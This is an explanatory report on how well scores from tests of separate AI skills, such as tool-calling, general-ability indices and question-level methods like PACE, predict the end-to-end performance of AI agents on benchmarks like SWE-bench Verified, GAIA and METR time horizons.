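# Whether tests of separate AI skills predict what systems with tools and memory can do

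## What is measured, what is built, and what a forecast says

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take one action after another until it finishes a task. Developers have long tested models one skill at a time, with sets of maths problems, short programming exercises or questions about a long document. These tests are cheap to run and numerous. But a growing share of AI use involves agents, and a maths score is at best indirect evidence of whether an agent can, for example, repair a company's software. This report is about how good that evidence is.

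Researchers disagree about how to predict what an agent can do. Some expect scores on tests of separate skills to predict it well, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on most of the rest. Others try to work out an agent's ability from the abilities of its parts, and a third group trusts only tests of the assembled agent. Much of the dispute depends on how an agent works, so it makes sense to start with one agent doing one job.

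### One bug fix, step by step

The job comes from SymPy, a free Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) with the message "'kern' referenced before assignment", which means the code tried to read a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the report as an example of a clear, fair test problem.

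Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the mechanism inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Around the model runs an ordinary program, the scaffold, which prompts the model and carries out its requests. Applied to the SymPy bug, the loop would go roughly like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt: general instructions, a list of the tools on offer, the name of the working folder, and the bug report.
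2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool call. On this first pass it would probably request a search of SymPy's files for the word `kernS`.
3. The model cannot search anything itself. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model now has the name of the file that holds the function, and requests its text. Later passes might bring a short script that reproduces the crash, an edit to the faulty lines, and a second run of the script to see whether the crash has gone.
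5. When the model produces a closing message instead of a tool request, the loop ends.

Most researchers use "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for what runs the agent and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools the model works from.

Codex gives the model a crude form of memory by sending the whole conversation history again with every call. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls, this history can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter version. If that version omits a detail the model needs, the model has to find it again or work without it. Other scaffolds let the model write notes to a file and read them later. Codex also includes a planning tool with which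 the model can write and revise a list of steps, though a model can also plan in its ordinary output.

The combined system has a model, a scaffold, tools, some form of memory and some form of planning. A component test, which evaluates one skill in isolation, mostly measures the model. A programming exercise checks whether the model could write the corrected lines of `kernS`. A tool-call question checks whether it could word the search command properly, and a long-document question checks something like its reading of a prompt forty steps into a task. None of these tests measures how well the scaffold trims the history or what a broken tool returns.

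Tests of separate skills also leave out some of what the model itself does. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide the agent's work into seven operations that recur in its loop: interpreting the goal, keeping track of the state of the task, planning, choosing an action, monitoring progress, recovering from errors, and deciding when to stop. They could score recovery only on runs where the agent had already made an error and had a chance to respond to it, which can't happen in a test that consists of a single model call.

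### Component tests and end-to-end tests

The best-known component test of tool use comes from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* by Patil, Mao and colleagues. The test pairs plain-English requests with descriptions of functions that a program could call. A simple question might combine a request for the weather in two cities with a description of a weather function; the correct answer is two calls, one for each city. The checker examines the structure of each call without having to run it, so the benchmark can grow to thousands of functions.

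In the single-turn part of BFCL, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out, the calls within one question are independent, so no call needs the output of an earlier one. In the SymPy job nearly every call does. The agent can't request the right file until the search has turned up its name, and it can't sensibly edit the function until it has the text. (BFCL has since gained multi-step sections with memory and changing state, so a "BFCL score" can mean either sort of test. It pays to check which.)

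An end-to-end test scores the combined system on whether it finished a whole task. The standard example in software is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, including the SymPy crash. The agent gets the report and the code, and has to edit the code so that it passes tests the agent never sees. Some of these tests failed because of the bug, and the rest check that the edit hasn't broken anything that already worked. For the SymPy bug, the deciding test runs `kernS` on the expression that used to crash it and compares the result with the correct one. The agent's closing message doesn't affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

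*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general assistants with 466 questions, each with one short, checkable answer that usually takes several steps to reach. One sample question is how many people a particular 2018 trial on acne patients enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (the answer is 90). People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15% correctly in 2023. Mialon and colleagues chose not to list the required skills in detail because most questions can be solved through different combinations of them. For example, one assistant may remember a fact that another has to look up. This makes it hard to compute a GAIA score from a fixed list of skills.

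*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms, with a second language model playing the customer. In the telecoms tasks, both the agent and the customer have tools. The agent can enable roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone. A task counts as solved if the records and the phone end up in the right state. When agents had to talk a customer through the steps instead of controlling every tool themselves, their success rate fell by about 20 percentage points. The underlying faults were the same in both versions, so a test of technical troubleshooting alone would not have shown the drop.

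METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, converts end-to-end results into a length of time. It pays skilled people to do its tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people need for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent can run unattended. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. An agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that horizons above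 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

Before running the full test on a new model, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it, and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. This is called elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a fixed model through prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Anyone who forecasts a model's score on an agent test is therefore also forecasting how well somebody will set it up.

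End-to-end tests are also imperfect measures of what agents can do. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had material flaws, mostly tests that reject correct fixes. The rate for all 500 problems is presumably lower, because the audit focused on suspicious ones. Every leading model checked for contamination could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Much of the research on forecasting agent performance still uses SWE-bench Verified as its target, so even an accurate forecast predicts a score that partly reflects faulty grading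 and memorised answers.

### Why anyone wants a forecast

End-to-end tests are expensive, which is one reason to forecast their results instead. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $0.008 per BFCL question, $0.38 per GAIA question and $1.19 per SWE-bench Verified task. At that price, running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once costs about $600. Careful testers repeat each task, because agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. With six attempts per task, METR's usual number on its own tasks, the total exceeds $3,500 for one model in one scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, and notes that a single benchmark can take weeks if the tasks run one after another. *PACE* offers its forecasting method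 as a substitute at less than a hundredth of the cost. Another reason to forecast is that scaffolds keep changing after a model's release. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, notes in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot test it in a scaffold that nobody has written yet, so any belief about how it will perform there is a forecast.

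### Four things a forecast can claim

Forecasts about agents come in different strengths, and people often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that one model will make a better agent than another, which is enough for a company choosing between suppliers. A stronger claim is that a model will reach a particular score, such as solving 62% of SWE-bench Verified. Song and colleagues treat ranking models and predicting their scores as separate goals and fit a separate formula for each.

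Safety decisions often require predicting whether an agent will pass a threshold. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several signals of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. If the threshold is 60%, a five-point error is harmless when the forecast is 30%, but it makes the prediction nearly useless when the forecast is 58%, because the actual score could fall on either side of the threshold.

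The last claim is about why an agent will succeed or fail and what would change the result. A forecast can rank models well without helping to answer this. Song and colleagues' method searches 19 cheap benchmarks for the 100 questions whose results best track a given agent score. With the questions it chose for SWE-bench Verified, it picked the stronger of two models about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet 65 of the 100 questions test the understanding of images, and SWE-bench Verified consists of text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models in the study could already handle the programming questions, so those questions hardly separated one model from another, while the visual ones did. This is a reasonable way to rank models, but it doesn't explain how agents fix bugs, and a developer who trained a model on visual puzzles to make it better at fixing bugs would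 very likely waste money.

End-to-end scores don't show why a system did poorly either. Guo and colleagues observe that a model with a low score may have lacked an ability, or may have had it and failed to use it during the run.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers in this field mostly report three measures of accuracy, and it is easy to rely on the wrong one. Suppose four agents, A to D, later score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test, and the agents the forecaster learned from averaged 55. Here are three invented forecasts, alongside the baseline of guessing 55 for every agent.

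| | A | B | C | D | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Predictive skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | | | |
| Guess the average | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | undefined | 10 | 0 |
| Cautious forecast | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Inflated forecast | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 1.0 | 20 | −2.20 |
| Swapped forecast | 50 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.60 |

Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) compares only the agents' predicted order with their actual order. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The inflated forecast has a rank correlation of 1 even though every number in it is 20 points too high.

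Mean absolute error is the average size of a forecast's errors, in points. It identifies the inflated forecast but doesn't distinguish the cautious forecast from the swapped one, which has A and B the wrong way round.

Predictive skill asks whether the forecast beat the lazy option. The version that Guo and colleagues use is

skill = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

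The cautious forecast has errors of 10, 5, 0 and 5, whose squares add up to 150. Guessing the average, 55, for every agent gives errors of 15, 5, 5 and 15, whose squares add up to 500. The forecast's skill is therefore 1 − 150/500, or 0.70. A perfect forecast scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. A score below 0 means the forecast was less accurate than guessing the average, which takes no knowledge of the individual agents.

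None of the three measures shows whether a forecast places agents on the correct side of a threshold. If the threshold is 68, only agent D crosses it. The cautious forecast has the best figures in the table but predicts 65 for D, which is below the threshold, while the swapped forecast correctly places D above it.

In real results also, a smaller average error does not always come with a better ranking. For GAIA, the forecasts of Song and colleagues missed by 5.8 points on average, with a rank correlation of 0.79. For SWE-bench Verified, they missed by only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was lower, at 0.67. The most likely reason is that the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified were close together, so the models were hard to rank even with small errors. Guo and colleagues used component scores to forecast how 15 models would do on a set of banking tasks from τ²-bench. For each forecast,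 they left out every model from the same family as the one being forecast. The average miss was 6.9 points, against 8.5 for guessing the average, with a rank correlation of 0.42 and a skill of 0.38. The component scores gave some information about the agents, but hardly enough to choose between two models of similar strength.

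## The view that one general ability predicts agent performance

The banking forecasts make component scores look like weak evidence, but some researchers expect more of them. On public leaderboards, models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, even when the tests have little in common. A model therefore seems to have something like an overall level, which a few cheap tests are enough to estimate. A forecaster can use results from earlier models to plot how agent scores rise with that level, then use the curve to predict a new model's agent score. The forecaster doesn't need to know which skills the agent will use, since they all improve together.

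Epoch AI measured this regularity by comparing how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding.

Epoch warns that agreement between benchmarks depends heavily on the range of models compared. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only about a year of releases can differ more in how they rank models.

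### From many scores to one number

The usual way to summarise a table of scores is principal component analysis. With two tests, each model can be plotted as a dot on a graph, with its maths score on the horizontal axis and its coding score on the vertical axis. If the scores rise together, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along it is a weighted sum of its two scores, and this number captures most of the difference between models. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the rest, which here is how far a model's scores favour maths or coding. The same procedure works for 20 tests, where the graph has 20 dimensions.

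How much the first component captures follows from the correlations. If *n* tests on a common scale all correlate with one another at *r*, its share of the variance (the standard measure of spread) is

share = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.73 between them, the first component accounts for about 75% of the variance. A large first component therefore follows from the high correlations and isn't separate evidence that models have a single underlying ability.

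### Forecasting GPT-4 from weaker models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) was an early success for this view. It covers about 100 public models. Its main analysis used 77 base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks were ordinary tests of separate skills, such as general knowledge, common sense, school maths and writing short programs. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97%.

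The share of variance that one factor explains depends on which tests are in the table. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. In Epoch's more recent data, the first component explains only about half. Epoch's table includes agent tasks, video and research-level maths, which would help explain the lower share.

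To get from components to agent scores, Ruan and colleagues needed a curve. A straight line eventually runs below 0% or above 100%, so they used an S-shaped one:

σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*x*).

Here *x* is a weighted sum of the model's positions on the three components, plus a constant. The curve gives 12% at *x* = −2, 50% at 0, 88% at 2 and 98% at 4. The same gain in ability therefore adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 10 near the top.

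The agent scores came from AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. For each collection, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the weaker 90% of models and used it to forecast the top 10%, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The squared errors they report correspond to typical misses of about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. The forecasts were real extrapolations, since the models in the fit scored more than 10 points lower, but there were only three, all for agents in simple scaffolds.

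Ruan and colleagues also found that the formula gave a programming test the largest weight for both collections, which they take as a sign that programming drives agent performance. The other weights are harder to believe, with maths at −0.42 for AgentBench and 2.28 for AgentBoard, and general knowledge at 2.34 and −0.10. When predictors rise and fall together, weight can shift from one to another with little change in the formula's forecasts, so the weights are a poor guide to which abilities agents need.

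### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan and colleagues had almost every score for every model. Recent models rarely offer that, because developers and testers keep switching to harder benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a method that copes with the gaps, and Epoch uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(*α_b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*)).

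*C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α_b* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the table. Models that took different tests can still be compared if their results overlap with those of other models. If models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C have both taken a hard one, then B links A to C. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, and the public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses Bayesian modelling to calculate the uncertainty in its estimates.

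Ho and colleagues tested whether this number predicts agent performance by comparing it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and checked it on the rest. The R², which has the same formula as predictive skill, was 0.85 on the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond, a single test of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², even though it consists of software tasks for agents, as METR's tests mostly do. Some of these comparisons involve only a handful of models, but they suggest that many mixed tests can forecast an agent score better than one test that resembles the target.

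The fitted line is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58).

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 in the paper's units, which predicts a horizon of about three hours. METR measured two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, so a small error in the index causes a large error in the predicted hours. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that the horizon doubles with roughly every five points on the public scale.

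The index did not include METR's tasks at launch, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out, so the fit isn't circular. But it does include other agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. The R² of 0.85 is therefore better evidence that general ability predicts agent performance than that component tests do. A fit without the agent benchmarks would test the component tests more fairly.

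Anthropic calculates its own version of the index with additional internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* takes the values from a published chart and finds that they correlate with the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, with an R² above 0.99. It forecasts a horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. The fit is strong, but any two measures that rise with each release will correlate closely. The forecast is also hard to check because METR trusts its tasks only up to 16 hours.

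### PACE and its hundred questions

PACE predicts agent scores directly from results on individual questions, without a general scale. Song and colleagues had results from 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Coder, on 19 non-agentic benchmarks with 44,238 questions in total. They forecast scores on the agent benchmarks GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench. SWE-bench Multimodal consists of bug reports with images such as screenshots. In SWT-Bench, the agent writes a test that fails before a bug is fixed and passes afterwards.

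Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, used the other 13 to choose 100 questions and fit a formula, and then used the formula to predict the agent score of the one left out. They chose some questions only because the results best tracked the agent scores. For the others, they also considered how much each question contributed to the main patterns in the whole table, using a method closely related to principal component analysis. Because agent scores depend partly on chance, they fitted the formula to many random resamplings of the agent tasks, which raised the average rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.81.

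| Agent benchmark | Average miss, in points | Rank correlation | Picked the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The models' scores were fairly close together, so PACE's average error of 3.8 points is less impressive than it sounds. Song and colleagues also tried the lasso, a standard regression method, at several settings. At the most restrictive setting, its forecasts had a rank correlation of zero with the actual scores but still missed by only 7.5 points on average, which is probably close to the error from guessing the average score for every model. PACE's error is about half that.

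With 25 questions instead of 100, the forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, and the rank correlation was 0.83. This fits the idea of one general ability rather well. If the forecasts depended on a detailed profile of skills, removing three quarters of the questions should have reduced their accuracy more.

Some questions will also match the agent scores by chance, because thirteen models can produce only 8,192 different patterns of right and wrong answers, far fewer than the number of questions in the pool. For example, even at its best settings, the lasso missed by half a point on the models used to fit it and by 5.7 points on the models left out. PACE did much better on unseen models, but 11 of those 14 had a relative from the same developer in the fit. Guo and colleagues removed such relatives from their own test because they make forecasting easier.

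The biggest limitation is that all the agent scores came from a single scaffold, OpenHands. Using one scaffold is sensible for comparing models, but it removes one of the main ways agents differ. PACE's formula has no input for the scaffold, so a model gets the same forecast in any scaffold. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on SWE-bench, scores differed by more than 25 points between scaffolds, several times PACE's average error. PACE forecasts a model's score inside OpenHands, and Song and colleagues leave open whether the method works for other scaffolds or sets of tools.

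### Why visual puzzles help to predict bug fixing

PACE chose 65 image questions for SWE-bench Verified, mostly from VisualWebBench (34 questions about web pages) and VisualPuzzles (29). It chose only 25 for SWE-bench Multimodal, where the bug reports do contain images. If the method were finding the skills each task requires, it should have chosen more image questions for SWE-bench Multimodal than for SWE-bench Verified.

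It finds questions that separate strong models from weak ones, regardless of subject. Similarly, children's shoe sizes predict how well they read, because both increase with age.

Song and colleagues nevertheless present the chosen questions as a profile of what each agent benchmark requires. The profile for GAIA looks sensible, with many questions on planning and on following precise instructions. But the same procedure selected the visual puzzles for SWE-bench Verified, so even a sensible-looking profile could merely reflect which questions happened to separate these 14 models. Song and colleagues warn that the weights on individual questions may be unreliable.

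The forecast works as long as skill at visual puzzles and skill at fixing bugs rise together. An excellent programming model that can't process images would fail most of the chosen questions and get a forecast that is far too low. A developer who knew the questions could also train on them and raise the forecast without improving the agent, a risk that Song and colleagues acknowledge.

### Models of similar strength

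People who choose a model for an agent usually compare a few strong candidates whose general ability is similar, and a measure of general ability helps least with that comparison. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73 because both reflect general ability, and the rest of each score is specific to the test. If the models being compared span only half the original range of ability and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to about 0.40. At a third of the range, it is 0.23.

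*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that six models with scores between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The paper also compares five general benchmarks with four agent benchmarks across about a dozen models and finds mostly weak correlations, many of them negative. With so few models, chance alone could turn a weak positive correlation into a negative one. A strong correlation was also harder to find because the general scores belong to base models and the agent scores to the same models after further training.

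That handicap is deliberate. Developers want to know during the expensive early stage of training whether a model will make a good agent, but a base model can't yet follow instructions well enough to act as one. APTBench therefore turns successful agent runs into short questions. Some give the base model a task and the first steps of a run, and the model must write the next command or choose from several possible next steps. In the SymPy job, a question might include the run up to the edit to `kernS`, and the model would have to decide whether to rerun the script that reproduces the crash. In other questions, the model must locate a bug or pick the statements in a report that a web page supports. APTBench has 3,727 questions on software and 2,255 on online research.

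The APTBench scores of base models correlated strongly with the later SWE-bench Verified scores of their finished versions. Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because many of the software questions use bugs from another selection of the SWE-bench collection. But scores on the research questions also tracked bug-fixing scores closely, which suggests that agent tasks share something that general knowledge and maths tests largely don't measure, at least among models of similar strength. The evidence is limited, though. Several models from the MMLU comparison are missing from the APTBench one because their base versions are not public, so the two comparisons don't cover quite the same models.

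Tests that more closely resembled real agent work weren't always better predictors either. The correlations became stronger when Qin and colleagues removed questions with very long prompts, although long prompts are normal for agents. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored zero at writing the next command in a bug fix, yet its finished version was among the best on SWE-bench Verified. Qin and colleagues suspect that some base models handle long texts poorly, a weakness that further training can evidently overcome.

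### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

None of this explains why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once. Both worlds would produce much the same table of scores, so a high correlation can't show which description is correct.

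AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, beat specialised systems at many language tasks after learning to predict ordinary web text.

Epoch's evidence comes from a second component in the ECI data, which is only slightly larger than random numbers would produce. Its weights are positive for agent benchmarks, including simulated office work, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio. They are negative for video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude, while the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product, and it counts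 this as a little evidence for the contingent world.

This small component matters more for forecasting agents than its size suggests, because it is the part of the scores that distinguishes agent tasks from other tests. A forecast from one general number will tend to miss in the same direction for the same developer. Ho and colleagues found this on SWE-bench Verified, where their formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The errors tended to go the other way on a test of recognising places in images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the software advantage persists in recent models, while the gap in maths may be closing. A forecaster could correct for these errors by taking the developer into account. The general level still matters more. GPT-5 is among the five least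 Claude-like models, but its time horizon was still over two hours.

The two explanations differ most over new kinds of system, such as an agent that works from its own notes for months or a large team of agents that divide a project among themselves. In the deep world, a forecaster could test a few existing models in the new system, work out how hard the task is, and place every other model on the same curve. In the contingent world, today's scores predict little about performance on the new task until developers start to train for it. Performance might then rise quickly while the general index barely moves.

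Even in the deep world, the early forecasts would probably be too low. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores cover only the flat bottom of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the general level, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would count as unusual. Developers' heavy investment in training environments for particular industries is more indirect evidence. It suggests that they don't expect general ability to cover those industries by itself, although Epoch notes that such training might also carry over well to other tasks.

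## The view that a system's ability can be worked out from its parts

A single score for general ability can rank models, but it doesn't show why an agent fails, and it offers little guidance on kinds of system that nobody has tested. Some researchers would rather calculate an agent's performance the way engineers calculate whether a bridge will hold before it is built, using the strength of the steel, the load and the equations that connect them. For an agent, the calculation would need a profile of its skills, a description of what the task demands, and a rule for combining them. If it predicted failure, it would also show which skill the task demands more of than the agent has. Researchers could also use it to forecast the performance of combinations of model, tools and memory that nobody has built, as long as someone has tested each part.

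Song and colleagues use a version of this argument to motivate PACE. They argue that fixing a SWE-bench bug takes planning, writing code and verifying the result, and that cheaper tests already measure all three, so SWE-bench scores should be predictable in principle. But PACE itself uses a purely statistical method rather than calculating scores from these skills, which would also require knowing how the skills combine.

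### Three rules for combining parts

Suppose fixing the SymPy crash has three parts: finding the faulty function, writing a correct edit and testing it properly. Suppose also that, on bugs of this kind, an agent succeeds at these parts 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

If the agent needs all three parts, the success rates multiply:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

Out of 1,000 bugs, the agent finds the function in 900. It writes a correct edit for 80% of those, or 720, and properly tests 70% of the 720, or 504. This assumes that success at one part doesn't change the odds of success at the next. If bugs that are easy to find are also easy to fix, the agent will write correct edits for more than 80% of the 900.

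If any one part is enough, the failure rates multiply instead. Imagine that the same three numbers belong to three ways of finding the function: searching the text, following the error message, and remembering the library from training. The agent misses the function only when all three fail, so its success rate is

1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.994.

Here the failures have to be independent, and the agent also has to recognise the right answer when its three methods disagree.

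Sometimes the system's success rate equals that of its weakest part, here 0.7. This happens when the same bugs are hard at every step. For example, if the agent can find the function for the easiest 90% of bugs, write the edit for the easiest 80% and test the easiest 70%, it completes exactly the easiest 70%.

If the agent instead never fails at more than one part of the same bug, the failure rates add up to 60%, and it fixes only 40% of the bugs. The same three component scores are therefore compatible with any success rate from 0.4 to 0.7, even when the task is known to need all three parts. A tester could narrow the range by running all three component tests on the same bugs and recording which failures coincide. Published component scores usually come from unrelated sets of questions, so they can't show which failures coincide.

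An agent also uses the same skills many times in one task, and experiments are needed to find out whether their success rates still multiply together when the task is long.

### Retries and checkers

An agent that fails can often try again. If the imaginary agent gets three independent attempts, and a perfect checker picks out any correct fix, it fails only when all three attempts fail:

1 − (1 − 0.504)³ ≈ 0.88.

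Retries raise the success rate from about half to almost nine in ten without any improvement in the model.

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct fixes but also 20% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first fix that passes. Each attempt then has a 45% chance of ending in a correct submission (0.504 × 0.9), a 10% chance of ending in a wrong one (0.496 × 0.2), and a 45% chance of rejection and another attempt. Over three attempts, the agent submits a correct fix about 75% of the time, a wrong fix 16% of the time and nothing 9% of the time. Even with unlimited attempts, the success rate would not exceed 82%, because a wrong fix sometimes passes before a correct one turns up.

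Repeated attempts at a task can also fail together. METR's GPT-5 agent always solved a third of its tasks, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on that last third, which makes its overall success rate 50%. With three tries and a perfect checker, the formula for independent attempts predicts 88%. But retries help only on the tasks it sometimes solves, so the true figure is about 63%, and no number of attempts will take it past two thirds. A forecaster who knows only the average success rate can't tell whether attempts fail independently or together.

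### Finding the faulty part

A developer can also use the rules to decide where to spend effort. If the success rates multiply, raising the imaginary agent's testing from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the total from 0.504 to 0.576, while raising its searching from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.56. If the weakest part sets the total, better searching does not raise it. A developer could not make either calculation from the end-to-end score alone.

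Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on coding benchmarks, argue for testing components mainly because a system's overall score doesn't show which part caused a failure. They work at Tessl, a software company, and built an open-source system called NS2 in which one agent splits a feature request into smaller jobs, others write the code, and further agents review and test it. When such a system fails a task, the developers have to remove or replace parts one at a time and run everything again, and a single run can take hours. Gorinova and colleagues want to evaluate components separately, much as programmers test single pieces of software as well as the assembled program. They think end-to-end tests are still needed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored anywhere from 58% to 80% depending on the scaffold, and a test of the model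 alone could not have revealed that range.

This argument is easier to defend than the claim that component scores predict how the whole system performs. A programmer whose date function fails its own test has found a defect, even though a program can pass every such test and still not work. Guo and colleagues pointed out that an agent with a low score may have lacked an ability or had it and not used it, and component tests can help tell which. If the model can write the `kernS` edit when given the function, but the agent never produces the edit during a run, the developer should probably look at the search, the memory or the prompt before retraining the model.

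### ADeLe: tasks and models on the same scales

None of the three rules helps if the component test is easier than the job. A model that writes correct code for 80% of short exercises may fix a far smaller share of SymPy bugs. The best-developed answer to this problem is ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026).

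ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, with levels that roughly follow schooling, from primary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The time scale, called Volume, is included because length can make a question hard even when it demands little skill. Ten simple additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent.

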